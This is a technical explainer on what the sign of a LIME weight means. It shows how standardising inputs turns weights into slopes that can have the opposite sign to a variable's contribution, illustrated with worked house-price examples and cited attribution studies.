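# What the sign of a LIME weight says about a prediction, and why it can mislead when inputs are normalised

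## How LIME produces a weight for each variable

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. People use it on "black-box" models, such as neural networks and large random forests, which turn inputs into a prediction in too many steps for anyone to follow. LIME generates many artificial cases, records the model's output for each one, and fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate, to those outputs. Artificial cases that resemble the case being explained have more influence on the fit. The surrogate has a coefficient for each variable, and LIME reports these coefficients, which can be positive or negative, as the variables' weights.

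Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to help people decide whether to act on a prediction. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME picks out a few entries from the patient's history. Sneezing and headache appear in green because they contribute to the prediction, and the absence of fatigue appears in red because it is evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge to judge whether the prediction rests on good grounds. To do that, she has to read the sign of each weight as a fact about this patient, for example that the headache moved the prediction towards flu. That reading is right in this example because of the kind of inputs the surrogate works on.

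### What the surrogate optimises

Let f be the black-box model, x the case to explain and g a candidate surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term is a loss. It measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and πₓ(z) stands for the closeness of a generated case z to x. The second term penalises complexity, because a linear model with hundreds of non-zero weights is no help to a human reader. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted squared error:

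L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which controls how fast a generated case loses influence as its distance from x grows. The generated cases, each with its degree of influence, form the neighbourhood. The function f receives the full generated case z, while g receives z′, a simplified description of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to cap the number of nonzero weights at K. Finding the best surrogate under this cap is computationally intractable, so they first pick K variables with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then compute the weights of those variables by least squares.

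LIME fits weights that help the surrogate track the model's output across the neighbourhood. The loss has no term for whether a variable raised or lowered f(x), and what a weight means for x depends on how z′ encodes x.

### Words, image patches and categories

In the 2016 paper, every entry of z′ is 0 or 1. Each entry records whether a word is present in a text, or whether a patch of similar pixels in an image is visible or greyed out. The document being explained has a 1 in every position that LIME varies, because it contains all of its own words. LIME generates new cases by changing some of those 1s to 0s.

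The intercept is the surrogate's output when all its inputs are zero, which here means a document with every word deleted. (The formula in the paper, g(z′) = w · z′, omits the intercept, but the software fits one.) The surrogate's output for the full document is the intercept plus the sum of all the weights, so deleting one word changes that output by the word's weight. The weight therefore equals the word's contribution, meaning how much the word's presence changes this prediction compared with its absence.

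In an example from LIME's code repository, which uithub reproduces, a random forest sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and gives one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. LIME attributes 0.14 of this to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both of which come from the message header. Deleting the two words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the accompanying blog post reports a result close to that.

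Table columns that hold categories work in much the same way. In a tutorial on nbviewer, the package's developers explain a random forest's prediction that a particular mushroom is poisonous, which it gives a probability of 1.0. The input "odor=foul" receives a weight of about 0.25. To check this weight, they replace the foul odour with each of the eight other odours in the data and average the model's outputs according to how common those odours are. The probability of "poisonous" falls to 0.77, a drop of 0.23. The comparison here is with other odours rather than with a missing word, as it was for text, but the weight still measures roughly how much the foul odour contributed to the prediction for this mushroom.

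### Numerical columns

A numeric variable, such as a patient's age, can't be removed from a case, so the surrogate needs another way to represent it. The Python package offers two, which the user selects with the `discretize_continuous` setting. According to LIME's reference manual, the default is `True`, which replaces each number with a yes-or-no input for whether the value lies in the same range, or bin, as that of the explained case. With `False`, the surrogate uses the numbers themselves in standardised form. According to the tutorial, the developers made bins the default because they "make for more intuitive explanations". The default has probably not changed since, as the most recent change to the code dated from July 2024 when Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, a page that tracks the repository, last checked in May 2025.

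Standardising a value means subtracting the column's mean from it and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean. If the mean age in a data set is 50 years and the standard deviation is 10, a patient aged 35 has a standardised age of z = (35 − 50) / 10 = −1.5. Every value below the mean becomes negative, and the mean becomes 0.

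The continuous mode is the simpler one, and Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the relevant source file, shows how it works. The package first computes the mean and standard deviation of each numerical column, which is one reason the user has to supply training data. It then fills a table of 5,000 rows, with the explained case in the first. It generates the other 4,999 at random, drawing each numerical column separately from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation. By default, the generated cases therefore cluster around the average of the data, wherever the explained case lies. The setting `sample_around_instance` moves the centre to the explained case. The package sends all the rows to the black-box model in their original units and stores the outputs.

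Next, LIME standardises the rows, even if the user has already done so, and measures each row's straight-line distance d from the explained case. It converts the distance into influence with the formula √exp(−d² / σ²), where the default kernel width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. For a table with 16 columns, the width is 3. If the explained case lies at the mean of all 16, a typical generated case is at a distance of about 4 and has 41% of the influence that an exact copy of the explained case would have. The weights are therefore not very local, because cases from across much of the data still affect them.

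An explanation lists up to ten variables by default. To choose them, the package fits a preliminary linear model on all the columns, multiplies each coefficient by the explained case's own standardised value, and keeps the ten products that are largest in absolute size. (If the user asks for six variables or fewer, the package adds them one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the fit.)

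The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. With b for the intercept, wⱼ for the weights and zⱼ for the standardised values of a generated case z, the package minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − b − Σ wⱼzⱼ)² + Σ wⱼ².

With thousands of rows, the penalty usually shrinks the weights very little. The package returns the intercept, the weights in order of absolute size, the surrogate's prediction for the explained case, and a score for how well the surrogate fits the neighbourhood. Although the package multiplies coefficients by the case's values to select variables, the weights it returns are the coefficients alone.

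### The default mode with bins

By default, the package cuts each numerical column at its quartiles, which normally gives four bins with about a quarter of the training cases in each. To generate a case, it draws a bin for each column according to how often that bin occurs in the training data, then draws a number inside the bin so that the black-box model has a complete input. For each column, the surrogate receives a 1 if the generated case is in the same bin as the explained case and a 0 otherwise, instead of the number itself. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Explaining the Explainer* that this step removes the obvious link between LIME's output and the model's gradient, the set of its slopes at the explained case.

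Weighting, selection and ridge regression then proceed as before, on different inputs:

| | Binned inputs (default) | Continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `discretize_continuous=True` | `discretize_continuous=False` |
| What the surrogate receives for a column | 1 for the explained case's bin, 0 for any other | the standardised value z |
| The explained case's own input | always 1 | any number, negative if the value is below the mean |
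| What the intercept describes | a case outside the explained case's bin in every column | a case at the mean of every column |

Binning also simplifies the distance between a generated case and the explained case to the square root of the number of columns in which their bins differ. With the default kernel width, a generated case that shares no bins with the explained case has 41% of full influence, however many columns the table has.

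### How far the settings matter

No formula gives the correct kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the problems at either extreme in the binned mode. If the width is very large, every generated case has influence and the surrogate has to approximate the model everywhere, which fails when the model is complicated. If it is very small, only cases that share every bin with the explained case have influence. Their rows are all ones, so the regression can recover only a constant. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

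Other versions of LIME have different defaults. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the same Python package but sets the kernel width to 25, so a generated case at distance 4 keeps 99% of full influence. The R version, lime, uses a different similarity measure, Gower's. When the user turns binning off, it draws generated cases from a smoothed estimate of the data's actual distribution instead of assuming a normal one. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* cites Laugel and colleagues (2018), who prefer to draw cases close to the explained one in the first place. Two people who report "the LIME weight" of a variable may therefore have computed different things.

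The weights also vary slightly between runs because LIME generates its cases at random. This is the least of the difficulties. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, in the default mode, the weights converge as the number of generated cases grows, and that their final values can be calculated from the settings and averages of the model's output.

### Which class the sign refers to

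For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class, and LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class the user wants to explain. The sign of a weight refers to that class. By default, the package explains the second class in its list. In the newsgroup example this is Christianity, so "Host" and "NNTP", whose presence raises the probability of atheism, have negative weights in the chart. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so explaining the other class reverses every sign and leaves every size unchanged. This does not hold for three or more classes, where a variable may have positive weights for two classes and a negative weight for a third. For a model that predicts a quantity such as a price, a positive sign refers to a higher predicted value.

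The LIME package draws positive weights as bars on one side, under the name of the class, and negative weights on the other. Beside the bars it prints a table of each variable's actual value, with each row coloured by the sign of the weight. Suppose a model predicts heart disease, the user has chosen continuous inputs, and age has a positive weight. For the patient aged 35, the table shows "age" and "35" in the colour of heart disease, and most readers will conclude that being 35 raised her predicted risk. That kind of conclusion was safe in the flu example because the inputs were symptoms, either present or absent. But this patient's standardised age is −1.5, so the positive weight may not mean that her age raised the prediction.

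## The difference between a slope and a contribution

In the heart-disease explanation, the slope for age is how the patient's predicted risk would change if she were older, and the contribution of age is how being 35 changes her predicted risk compared with being 50, the average age. When LIME works on standardised numbers, its weights are slopes.

A slope b is the change in the output for each one-unit increase in a variable, while the other variables stay fixed. Its unit is output per unit of input, such as percentage points of risk per year of age. A contribution compares the variable's actual value x with a reference value r. In a linear model,

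contribution = b(x − r).

A feature's contribution is its slope multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For age, the years cancel, so the contribution has the same unit as the output. Suppose predicted risk rises by 0.4 percentage points per year of age and the average age is 50. A 35-year-old patient's age then contributes 0.4 × (35 − 50) = −6 percentage points. Her age lowers the prediction even though the slope is positive, because she is younger than average.

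Much of the literature calls these two quantities sensitivity and attribution. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, define sensitivity as the change in the output for a unit change in one variable, and attribution as the variable's marginal contribution to the output. They tested explanation methods on artificial images of circles and squares. They could define sensitivity without a reference image, but had to choose one, a blank image, before they could state each pixel's correct contribution.

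### The four sign cases

A contribution is the product of a slope and a distance from the reference, and either of these can be negative. That gives four cases:

| | Value above the reference | Value below the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slope | raises the prediction | lowers the prediction |
| Negative slope | lowers the prediction | raises the prediction |

A feature's contribution has the same sign as its slope when the feature's value is above the reference, and the opposite sign when it is below. A value equal to the reference contributes nothing, however steep the slope.

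In the flu example, a symptom is coded 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and 0 is the natural reference. A symptom the patient has is therefore above the reference, so its weight and contribution have the same sign. With standardised numbers, the signs differ when the value is below the mean. If a variable is spread symmetrically around its mean, this happens in about half of all cases. If a few very large values pull the mean up, as they usually do for incomes, most people are below the mean, and for them the sign of the weight is the opposite of the contribution's sign.

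### Why a weight is not a share of the prediction

Suppose that the surrogate, written in the original units, is

g = a + Σ bⱼxⱼ.

Each value xⱼ equals the column's mean mⱼ plus a number of standard deviations, so xⱼ = mⱼ + sⱼzⱼ, where sⱼ is the standard deviation and zⱼ the standardised value. Putting this into the formula gives

g = (a + Σ bⱼmⱼ) + Σ (bⱼsⱼ)zⱼ.

The part in the first bracket is the surrogate's output for a case at the mean of every variable, which is the intercept that LIME returns. The product bⱼsⱼ is the weight wⱼ. It is still a slope, but per standard deviation instead of per year or per square metre, and because a standard deviation is positive, it has the same sign as bⱼ. The surrogate's prediction is therefore

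g = intercept + Σ wⱼzⱼ.

Each term wⱼzⱼ equals bⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), the variable's contribution relative to its mean. The surrogate's prediction is the sum of the intercept and these contributions, and generally not the sum of the intercept and the weights. A weight is only one of the two factors in a contribution, so a reader who sees only the weight can't tell whether xⱼ is above or below the mean.

### A small, new house

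Let a model predict the price of a house, in thousands of euros, as

price = 300 + 2 · area − 1.5 · age,

with the area in square metres and the age in years. The houses in the data have a mean area of 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and a mean age of 40 with a standard deviation of 20. The house to explain has an area of 70 and is 10 years old.

| | Area | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in original units | +2 per square metre | −1.5 per year |
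| Standardised value of this house | (70 − 100) / 30 = −1 | (10 − 40) / 20 = −1.5 |
| Weight (slope per standard deviation) | 2 × 30 = +60 | −1.5 × 20 = −30 |
| Contribution against the mean | 60 × (−1) = −60 | −30 × (−1.5) = +45 |

The model prices a house of average area and age at 300 + 200 − 60 = 440, and this house at 300 + 140 − 15 = 425. Area contributes −60 and age contributes +45, which accounts for the difference, since 440 − 60 + 45 = 425. This house is cheaper than the average one because it is small, but being fairly new makes up for most of that reduction.

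With binning off, LIME would report a weight of +60 for area and −30 for age. Because the model is linear, the surrogate can match it everywhere, so the kernel width and the random draws make practically no difference. The chart would show area in the colour for a higher price and age in the colour for a lower one, next to the values 70 and 10. A reader who took the colours to describe this house would conclude that its size had raised the price and its age had lowered it. Both conclusions are wrong, even though LIME calculated the weights correctly.

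Adding the weights to the intercept gives 440 + 60 − 30 = 470, the model's price for a 60-year-old house of 130 square metres, which is one standard deviation above the mean in both variables. For such a house, each weight equals its variable's contribution, and the colours would be right.

The weights do correctly describe how the prediction changes when an input changes. According to the model, an extension of 10 square metres would add 20,000 euros to the price, and each passing year takes off 1,500. A year from now, the contribution of the house's age will have fallen from +45 to +43.5 thousand euros, but it will still be positive because the house will still be newer than average. The slope is the rate at which the contribution changes as the input's value changes, so the two can have opposite signs.

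### Slopes and contributions in neural networks

Most models that people explain with LIME are not linear, and the house example doesn't show how often slopes and contributions have different signs in practice. We can estimate this roughly from the formula. If values fall equally often on either side of the mean, and the slope doesn't depend on the side, then slopes and contributions have the same sign half the time and their correlation is zero.

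Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, came close to this result in a problem they had built so that they would know the true contributions. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each giving the departure from the usual temperature at 458 grid points. The network had to predict the sum of 458 functions, one for each grid point. Each function equalled zero at the usual temperature, so its value was that point's exact contribution, with the usual temperature as the reference. A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output for the other 100,000.

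For one map, the network's slopes were negative over the eastern tropical and southern Pacific, where the true contributions were positive. The reverse was true over the tropical Atlantic. Across the whole map, slopes and true contributions had a correlation of −0.08. Multiplying each slope by the temperature departure at its grid point raised the correlation to about 0.8. Over all 100,000 test maps, the average correlation was almost zero for the slopes and around 0.8 for the products. Since the products contain the same slopes, poor slopes can't explain the low correlation. Mamalakis and colleagues had expected the mismatch on theoretical grounds and cite earlier work for the distinction between slopes and contributions, but their test shows how large the mismatch can be.

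Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) provide a second test in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They used Lorenz-63, a 1963 system of three equations in three variables that is a standard small example of chaos in weather and climate research. They trained a network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead and explained the forecasts with seven methods. One method returns slopes. Four return input-weighted scores, which they calculate by multiplying slopes by input values or by following related rules. The other two measure contributions against a reference that the user chooses. For each of 500 states of the system, every method produced nine numbers, one per input-output pair.

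The correlation between the slopes and the input-weighted scores was between −0.08 and 0.02. When Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, it rose to as much as 0.35, so the methods differed more on the direction of an input's influence than on its relative importance.

The same paper also gives a figure that sounds more reassuring, a sign agreement of 65% to 76%, but it comes from a different comparison. Higgs and colleagues calculated a correct answer for each type of method from the Lorenz equations, without the network. They then counted how often each method's signs matched these answers, leaving out the smallest quarter of the correct values, where numerical noise can decide the sign. Methods matched the answers for their own type 90% to 100% of the time, and those for another type 65% to 76%. The passage refers to "both families" although the paper has three,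 so the lower range may compare slopes with contributions, or two kinds of contribution with each other.

Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so 65% to 76% is modest. Higgs and colleagues attribute the agreement to the Lorenz equations, which fix the sign of each slope and so give all three types something in common. That can be only part of the explanation, because multiplying a slope by a negative input reverses its sign.

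LIME was not among the seven methods. Its weights on standardised inputs correspond to the slopes in this test, and those weights multiplied by the standardised values correspond to the input-weighted scores. But LIME fits its slopes over a much wider neighbourhood, so the exact correlations would probably differ.

### Explaining a wrong prediction

People also use LIME when a prediction has gone wrong. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) give the example of a building manager who wants to know which measurements are responsible when energy use differs greatly from a model's prediction. They prove that LIME gives the same weights whether it is applied to the error, f(x) − y, where y is the observed energy use, or to the prediction, f(x).

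The proof takes one step. For every generated case, the surrogate now has to match f minus the constant y, so the squared error for a generated case xₙ becomes

(f(xₙ) − y − b₀ − Σ wⱼxₙⱼ)²,

where b₀ is the intercept. The constant y and the intercept b₀ appear only as a sum. Lowering the intercept by y therefore restores the original fit, and the penalty on large weights doesn't involve the intercept. Idé and Abe give the proof for the lasso penalty, and the same step works for the ridge penalty in the Python package.

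Suppose the house from the example sells for 475, which is 50 more than the model predicted. If LIME is applied to the error (the prediction minus the sale price), it returns an intercept of 440 − 475 = −35 and the same weights as before, +60 and −30. If the house had sold for 375, the intercept would be 65 and the weights would still be the same, so the weights don't show whether the prediction was too high, too low or correct.

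Idé and Abe prove the same for Shapley values and integrated gradients, so this is not a reason to prefer contributions. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the prediction and the output at a chosen reference case among the variables. Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the house example, −60 and +45 add up to −15, the difference between the prediction for this house and the average prediction. These numbers stay the same whatever a buyer pays for the house. To explain an error, Idé and Abe propose a separate method that looks for the change in the inputs that would best reconcile the model with the observed value.

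Their paper also links the two quantities more generally. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards the explained case, LIME's weights approach the rate at which integrated-gradients contributions change when the reference is very close to the case. If the reference is the case itself, every contribution is zero and only the slopes are left.

### How two recent papers read a positive weight

Researchers who use LIME don't agree on what a positive weight means. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) states that positive weights increase the predicted value and negative ones decrease it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) states that a positive weight means the variable "makes the prediction higher than the average". On standardised numbers, both descriptions are wrong for any value below the mean. They may still be right in these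 papers, depending on the inputs that LIME used, but neither paper states whether binning was on.

Fernandes Machado and Huang study how to explain insurance prices to customers, and show LIME's ten largest weights for one building in a model of flood damage. Three of the weights are for different types of basement, and all three are positive, at 0.194, 0.005 and 0.005. A building has only one type of basement, so the presence of all three can't have raised its prediction. If the surrogate received a column for each type, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, at least two of the weights describe basements that this building doesn't have. If it instead received inputs recording whether each generated case matches the building, those weights describe the effect of not having these basements.

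We can't tell from these numbers whether the inputs were yes-or-no. If they were, the building's own inputs would all equal 1, so the intercept and the weights should add up to the surrogate's prediction. The intercept and the top ten weights add up to 0.388, which is close to the prediction of 0.398 in the same table. But the intercept and the largest weight alone add up to 0.378, and the 0.388 total leaves out the weights outside the top ten.

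Nanduri and colleagues standardise the numerical columns before they train their networks, and use LIME for detecting faults in power systems and predicting the energy use of buildings. Their description of a positive weight doesn't exactly fit either of LIME's modes. With binning on, the weight reflects a comparison with values in other ranges, not with the average, and with binning off it is a slope.

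Their LIME weights for energy use look like slopes. For a building whose energy use the network predicted well, "residential" and "commercial" both had large positive weights, although each building in the data has only one type. They also applied SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that reports contributions relative to an average prediction. For a well-predicted building, SHAP gave "residential" a positive contribution and "commercial" a negative one. For a badly predicted building, the signs were reversed.

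The four sign cases would produce this pattern. A residential building has a 0 in the commercial column, whose mean is about 0.35 because 35% of the buildings are commercial. That 0 is below the mean, so a positive slope gives a negative contribution. The same happens in a commercial building with the residential column, where the value is 0 and also below its mean. The match is only suggestive, because Nanduri and colleagues don't say whether the LIME and SHAP charts show the same buildings.

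They also use LIME to explain the network's mistakes. In the fault-detection task, they attribute one misclassification to a large negative weight for one of the voltages. In the energy-use task, they found similar LIME weights for the well-predicted and the badly predicted building. This is unsurprising given Idé and Abe's proof, because the weights don't depend on the observed energy use.

### The case for slopes

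*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) argues that slopes are the better choice when there is no reference case, because their meaning is well defined. Changing the reference changes a contribution, and can even reverse its sign, but it doesn't affect the slope at a given case. Someone who wants to know what would happen to the prediction if a value rose a little doesn't need a reference.

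Gaudel and colleagues designed a variant of LIME around this idea. They had found that LIME with binning off could return zero for every weight when the kernel width was very small, because almost all the influence fell on the explained case. Their variant, s-LIME, draws the generated cases close to the explained one and gives them all equal influence. For tables of numbers, the surrogate's inputs are the distances from the explained case, so that case has a 0 in every column. Multiplying each weight by the case's own input would always give zero, so the weights clearly aren't parts of the prediction. As the generated cases move closer to the explained one, the weights approach the model's true slopes at that case.

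*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) defends slopes as useful to someone who wants to change the outcome. Its example is the model f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), where the prediction is 2 and the slopes are (1, −1). Against a reference of zero, the contributions are (1, 1), which correctly divide the prediction into two equal parts. But if a scientist takes the contributions as a direction to move in and raises both variables by the same amount, the prediction doesn't change.

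In the house example, age contributes +45, but an owner who took this as advice to let the house get older would lose money. That owner has read a contribution as a slope, and it is just as wrong to read a slope as a contribution. Hui and colleagues accept that contributions do what they are meant to do, but ask for something more because they want to steer a climate model towards or away from an El Niño event. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk is above average can't find out from slopes alone.

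Slopes are also limited for questions about change, because they describe small changes and people's decisions often involve larger ones. Fernandes Machado and Huang give the example of a flood-insurance customer who moves the insured contents to the upper floors, which lowers the predicted loss ratio, the model's measure of claim severity, from 0.46 to 0.31. The reliable way to find the effect of such a change is to change the input and run the model again.

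Some models have no useful slopes. A random forest divides the range of each variable into steps and gives the same output everywhere within a step, so its exact slope is zero for almost every case. Gaudel and colleagues note that s-LIME returns zeros once the generated cases are close enough to the case being explained. They suggest drawing the cases from a wider region or using a rule-based explanation. A wider region gives nonzero weights, but they describe the average trend across that region, and the user has to choose its size, much as the user of a contribution has to choose a reference.

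## How normalising the inputs changes what the numbers mean

Standardising a variable combines two operations, dividing by the standard deviation and subtracting the mean. Neither can change the sign of a weight, but subtracting the mean can change the sign of a contribution. Take one variable with slope b, value x, mean m and standard deviation s, in a surrogate with intercept a. One line of algebra covers each operation:

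b · x = (b · s) · (x / s)

a + b · x = (a + b · m) + b · (x − m)

The division in the first line makes the input s times smaller, so the weight has to become s times larger for the output to stay the same. The weight keeps its sign because s is positive. The product of weight and input is still b · x, so the contribution doesn't change.

The second line subtracts the mean, m. The weight is b on both sides, but the amount b · m moves from the variable's term into the intercept. The variable's term becomes b · (x − m), its contribution relative to the mean. If b is positive and x is a positive number below the mean, b · x is positive but b · (x − m) is negative.

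Both lines rewrite an existing surrogate. When LIME fits a new surrogate to a nonlinear model, the division also affects the fit, because it changes the distances between cases and therefore how much influence each case has. Subtracting the mean doesn't change these distances, because the mean cancels out of every difference between two cases.

### Zero, the mean and the minimum

The small, new house from the earlier example has an area of 70 square metres and is 10 years old, and the model prices it at 425 thousand euros. Suppose that the smallest house in the data has 40 square metres and the newest has just gone up. Each reference then splits the same price differently:

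| Reference house | Model's price for it | Contribution of area | Contribution of age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 m², 0 years | 300 | +140 | −15 | 425 |
| Mean: 100 m², 40 years | 440 | −60 | +45 | 425 |
| Minimum: 40 m², 0 years | 380 | +60 | −15 | 425 |

The weight for area is positive in every row, both in its original form (+2 per square metre) and when standardised (+60 per standard deviation). The standardised weight equals the contribution against the minimum only by coincidence.

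All three rows are correct, but they are not equally useful. The +140 compares this house with one of 0 square metres, which doesn't exist. For some variables, the position of zero is also arbitrary. If a model's output rises with outdoor temperature, a day at −5 °C has a negative contribution relative to zero, but recording the temperature as 23 °F makes the contribution positive for the same day and model.

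With the minimum as reference, a feature's contribution never has the opposite sign to its slope, because no value in the data lies below the minimum. A reader who takes a positive weight to mean "raised the prediction" will therefore never be wrong about the sign. But the comparison is not very informative, because area "raises" the price of every house except the smallest, including houses that almost any buyer would call small.

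The mean is usually the most natural reference point for explaining why a case differs from a typical one, but it depends on the training data. If someone gives LIME the same model and the same house with a training table of city-centre flats, whose areas have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, the contribution of area becomes 2 × (70 − 60) = +20 instead of −60. The weight falls from +60 to +30 and remains positive.

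### Why weights need a common scale

Suppose the price model also added 10 thousand euros for each bathroom, and that the number of bathrooms had a standard deviation of 0.6.

| | Slope in original units | Standard deviation | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | +10 per bathroom | 0.6 | +6 |
| Area | +2 per square metre | 30 | +60 |

Bathrooms have five times the weight of area in original units, but area has ten times the weight of bathrooms once the inputs are standardised. The first ratio compares a whole bathroom with a single square metre, and it would change if area were measured in square feet, because the slope for area is only 0.19 per square foot. The standardised weight for area is +60 in either unit, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the slope shrinks.

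Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue in *bLIMEy*, a framework for building surrogate explanations from interchangeable parts, that the weights of a linear surrogate can be used to compare variables only if the variables share a common scale. Without one, they argue, the explanation is uninformative. They add that the variables should be reasonably independent. LIME meets the scale condition in both of its modes, they say, because yes-or-no inputs already share a scale and the package normalises the others.

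LIME's developers had the same reason for scaling the data, as Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who maintains the package, explained on GitHub in 2018. In *Add an option of scaling data*, the user AdamBacon1257624653 (2018) had noticed that LIME can generate its cases around the explained case but always standardises them with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The user proposed an option to base the scaling on the explained case too. Ribeiro declined because the scaling is there only to make weights comparable, and that should depend on the data set, not on the case.

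The algebra above shows that the division alone makes the weights comparable. Subtracting the mean isn't needed for this, but it makes the average case the reference. If the package subtracted the explained case's own values instead, the weights would be the same, but every product of weight and input would be zero, as in s-LIME. Setting `sample_around_instance` to true doesn't make this change, because the intercept and the products are still relative to the mean of the training data.

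### What one standard deviation amounts to

A standardised weight is the effect of a change of one standard deviation, which can be trivial for one variable and impossible for another. A patient's heart rate may rise by a standard deviation from climbing stairs, but an adult's height will never change by that much. In the house example, the weight of −30 for age describes 20 years of ageing, which no owner can bring about or reverse, and the weight of +6 for bathrooms describes six tenths of a bathroom. The scale makes weights comparable relative to how much houses differ from each other, but not in terms of cost, effort or what could happen to this house.

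When a feature is rare, its standardised weight can be much smaller than its contribution to a prediction for an instance that has it. Suppose a swimming pool adds 50 thousand euros to a house's price, 2% of the houses have one, and the pool column is 1 for these houses and 0 for the rest. The standard deviation of this column is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so the standardised weight is 50 × 0.14 = +7. For a house with a pool, the standardised value is (1 − 0.02) / 0.14 = 7, and the contribution is 7 × 7 = +49. For a house without one, the contribution is −1. A reader who compares the weights, +7 for the pool and +60 for area, will conclude that the pool hardly matters, even for a house where it contributes 49 thousand euros.

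The result is different if the user declares the pool column as categorical. In the source file that Hugging Face hosts, the package sets the mean of categorical columns to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, so it doesn't standardise them. For these columns, the surrogate's input records whether a generated case matches the explained one. A house with a pool then gets a weight of about +50 for having it, and a house without a pool gets about −50 for not having it. With binning off, one chart can therefore show weights for a complete switch from one category to another beside weights for a step of one standard deviation, and the lengths of their bars are not directly comparable.

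### Data that the user has already normalised

Standardising the data before training a model changes LIME's weights very little, because LIME standardises each column itself. A column that already has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 stays the same when LIME standardises it again. A column on any other linear scale, such as one that runs from 0 to 1, ends up with the same standardised values as the raw column. As long as the model gives the same predictions, the weights differ only because of rounding and the random draws.

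What does change is the number next to the weight. The package standardises the row for the surrogate, but for display it takes the row as the user supplied it and rounds it to two decimals. If the largest house in the data has 160 square metres, the same house can appear in any of these forms:

| What the user supplies | Value on display for area | Weight | Weight × displayed value |
|---|---|---|---|
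| Square metres | 70.00 | +60 | +4,200 |
| Standardised values | −1.00 | +60 | −60 |
| Values scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | +60 | +15 |

Only the product in the second row is a contribution. In the other two rows, the weight is per standard deviation but the value is in another unit, so the product has no meaning. A reader who knows to multiply weights by values can still get the wrong sign by using a value in the wrong unit.

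A reader also can't tell from the raw value of 70.00 which side of the mean it lies on, but can tell from the minus sign in "−1.00". The package's other chart, which uithub reproduces in the file `explanation.py`, shows even less. With binning off, it prints a numerical variable's name without any value, next to a green bar for a positive weight or a red bar for a negative one. The explanation object stores the standardised row as `scaled_row`, but neither chart uses it.

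Sparse tables, such as counts of thousands of different words, are an exception. They contain so many zeros that the software stores only the other entries. The package never bins these tables, even if the setting is on, and it doesn't subtract the mean, because that would turn the zeros into other numbers. The reference is therefore zero. Counts can't be negative, so a nonzero count's contribution has the same sign as its weight.

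The package divides each column of an ordinary table by its standard deviation, s, but multiplies each column of a sparse table by s, which looks like a mistake. In a sparse table, a variable whose weight would be b in its original units therefore gets a weight of b / s instead of b · s. This inflates the size of the weight when the variable hardly varies.

### Which variables make the list

When the user asks for more than six variables, the Python package keeps those with the largest products of weight and value. The LIME reference manual calls this value the "original data point", but the code uses the standardised value, so each product is a contribution relative to the variable's mean.

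The package therefore chooses variables by their contributions but lists them in order of their weights. For a 10-year-old house of 105 square metres, area contributes 60 × 5/30 = +10 and age contributes +45, but area is listed first because its weight is twice as large. If the house had exactly 100 square metres, area would contribute nothing and, in a table with many columns, would drop out of the explanation, although it has the steepest slope in the model. A variable's absence from a long list is therefore not evidence that the prediction is insensitive to it.

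LIME directly uses the explained case's own values to choose variables only when the user requests more than six. Raising the number from six to seven may therefore remove a variable if the case lies near that variable's mean, even if its slope is steep.

The R version, lime, also switches methods above six, but then ranks variables by the absolute size of the coefficient alone. Its fitting function does not standardise the variables, so with binning off the coefficients are in the units of the data. In the example with bathrooms, it would choose bathrooms (10) ahead of area (2). *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) lists further ways to rank variables with LIME. One multiplies the coefficient by the observed value, and another uses the order in which variables enter a lasso fit as its penalty decreases. A list of "the five most important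 variables according to LIME" is therefore incomplete without the ranking method.

### Plots that multiply the weight by the value

Some packages plot contributions, which they usually call effects. The clearest example of what centring does is in *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, a documentation page for the Python toolbox PiML. The page has a chart explaining a model's prediction of how many bikes people rent in a particular hour. For each variable, a thin stem shows the weight and a bar shows the effect, which is the weight multiplied by the variable's value.

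Without centring, the hour of the day has the largest effect, followed by the felt temperature and the humidity. With centring, which is the default, the effect of the hour becomes negligible because the case is from 11 in the morning, very close to the mean hour on a scale from 0 to 23. As PiML notes, the model is the same in both charts, and the intercept now includes most of the effect that the first chart showed for the hour.

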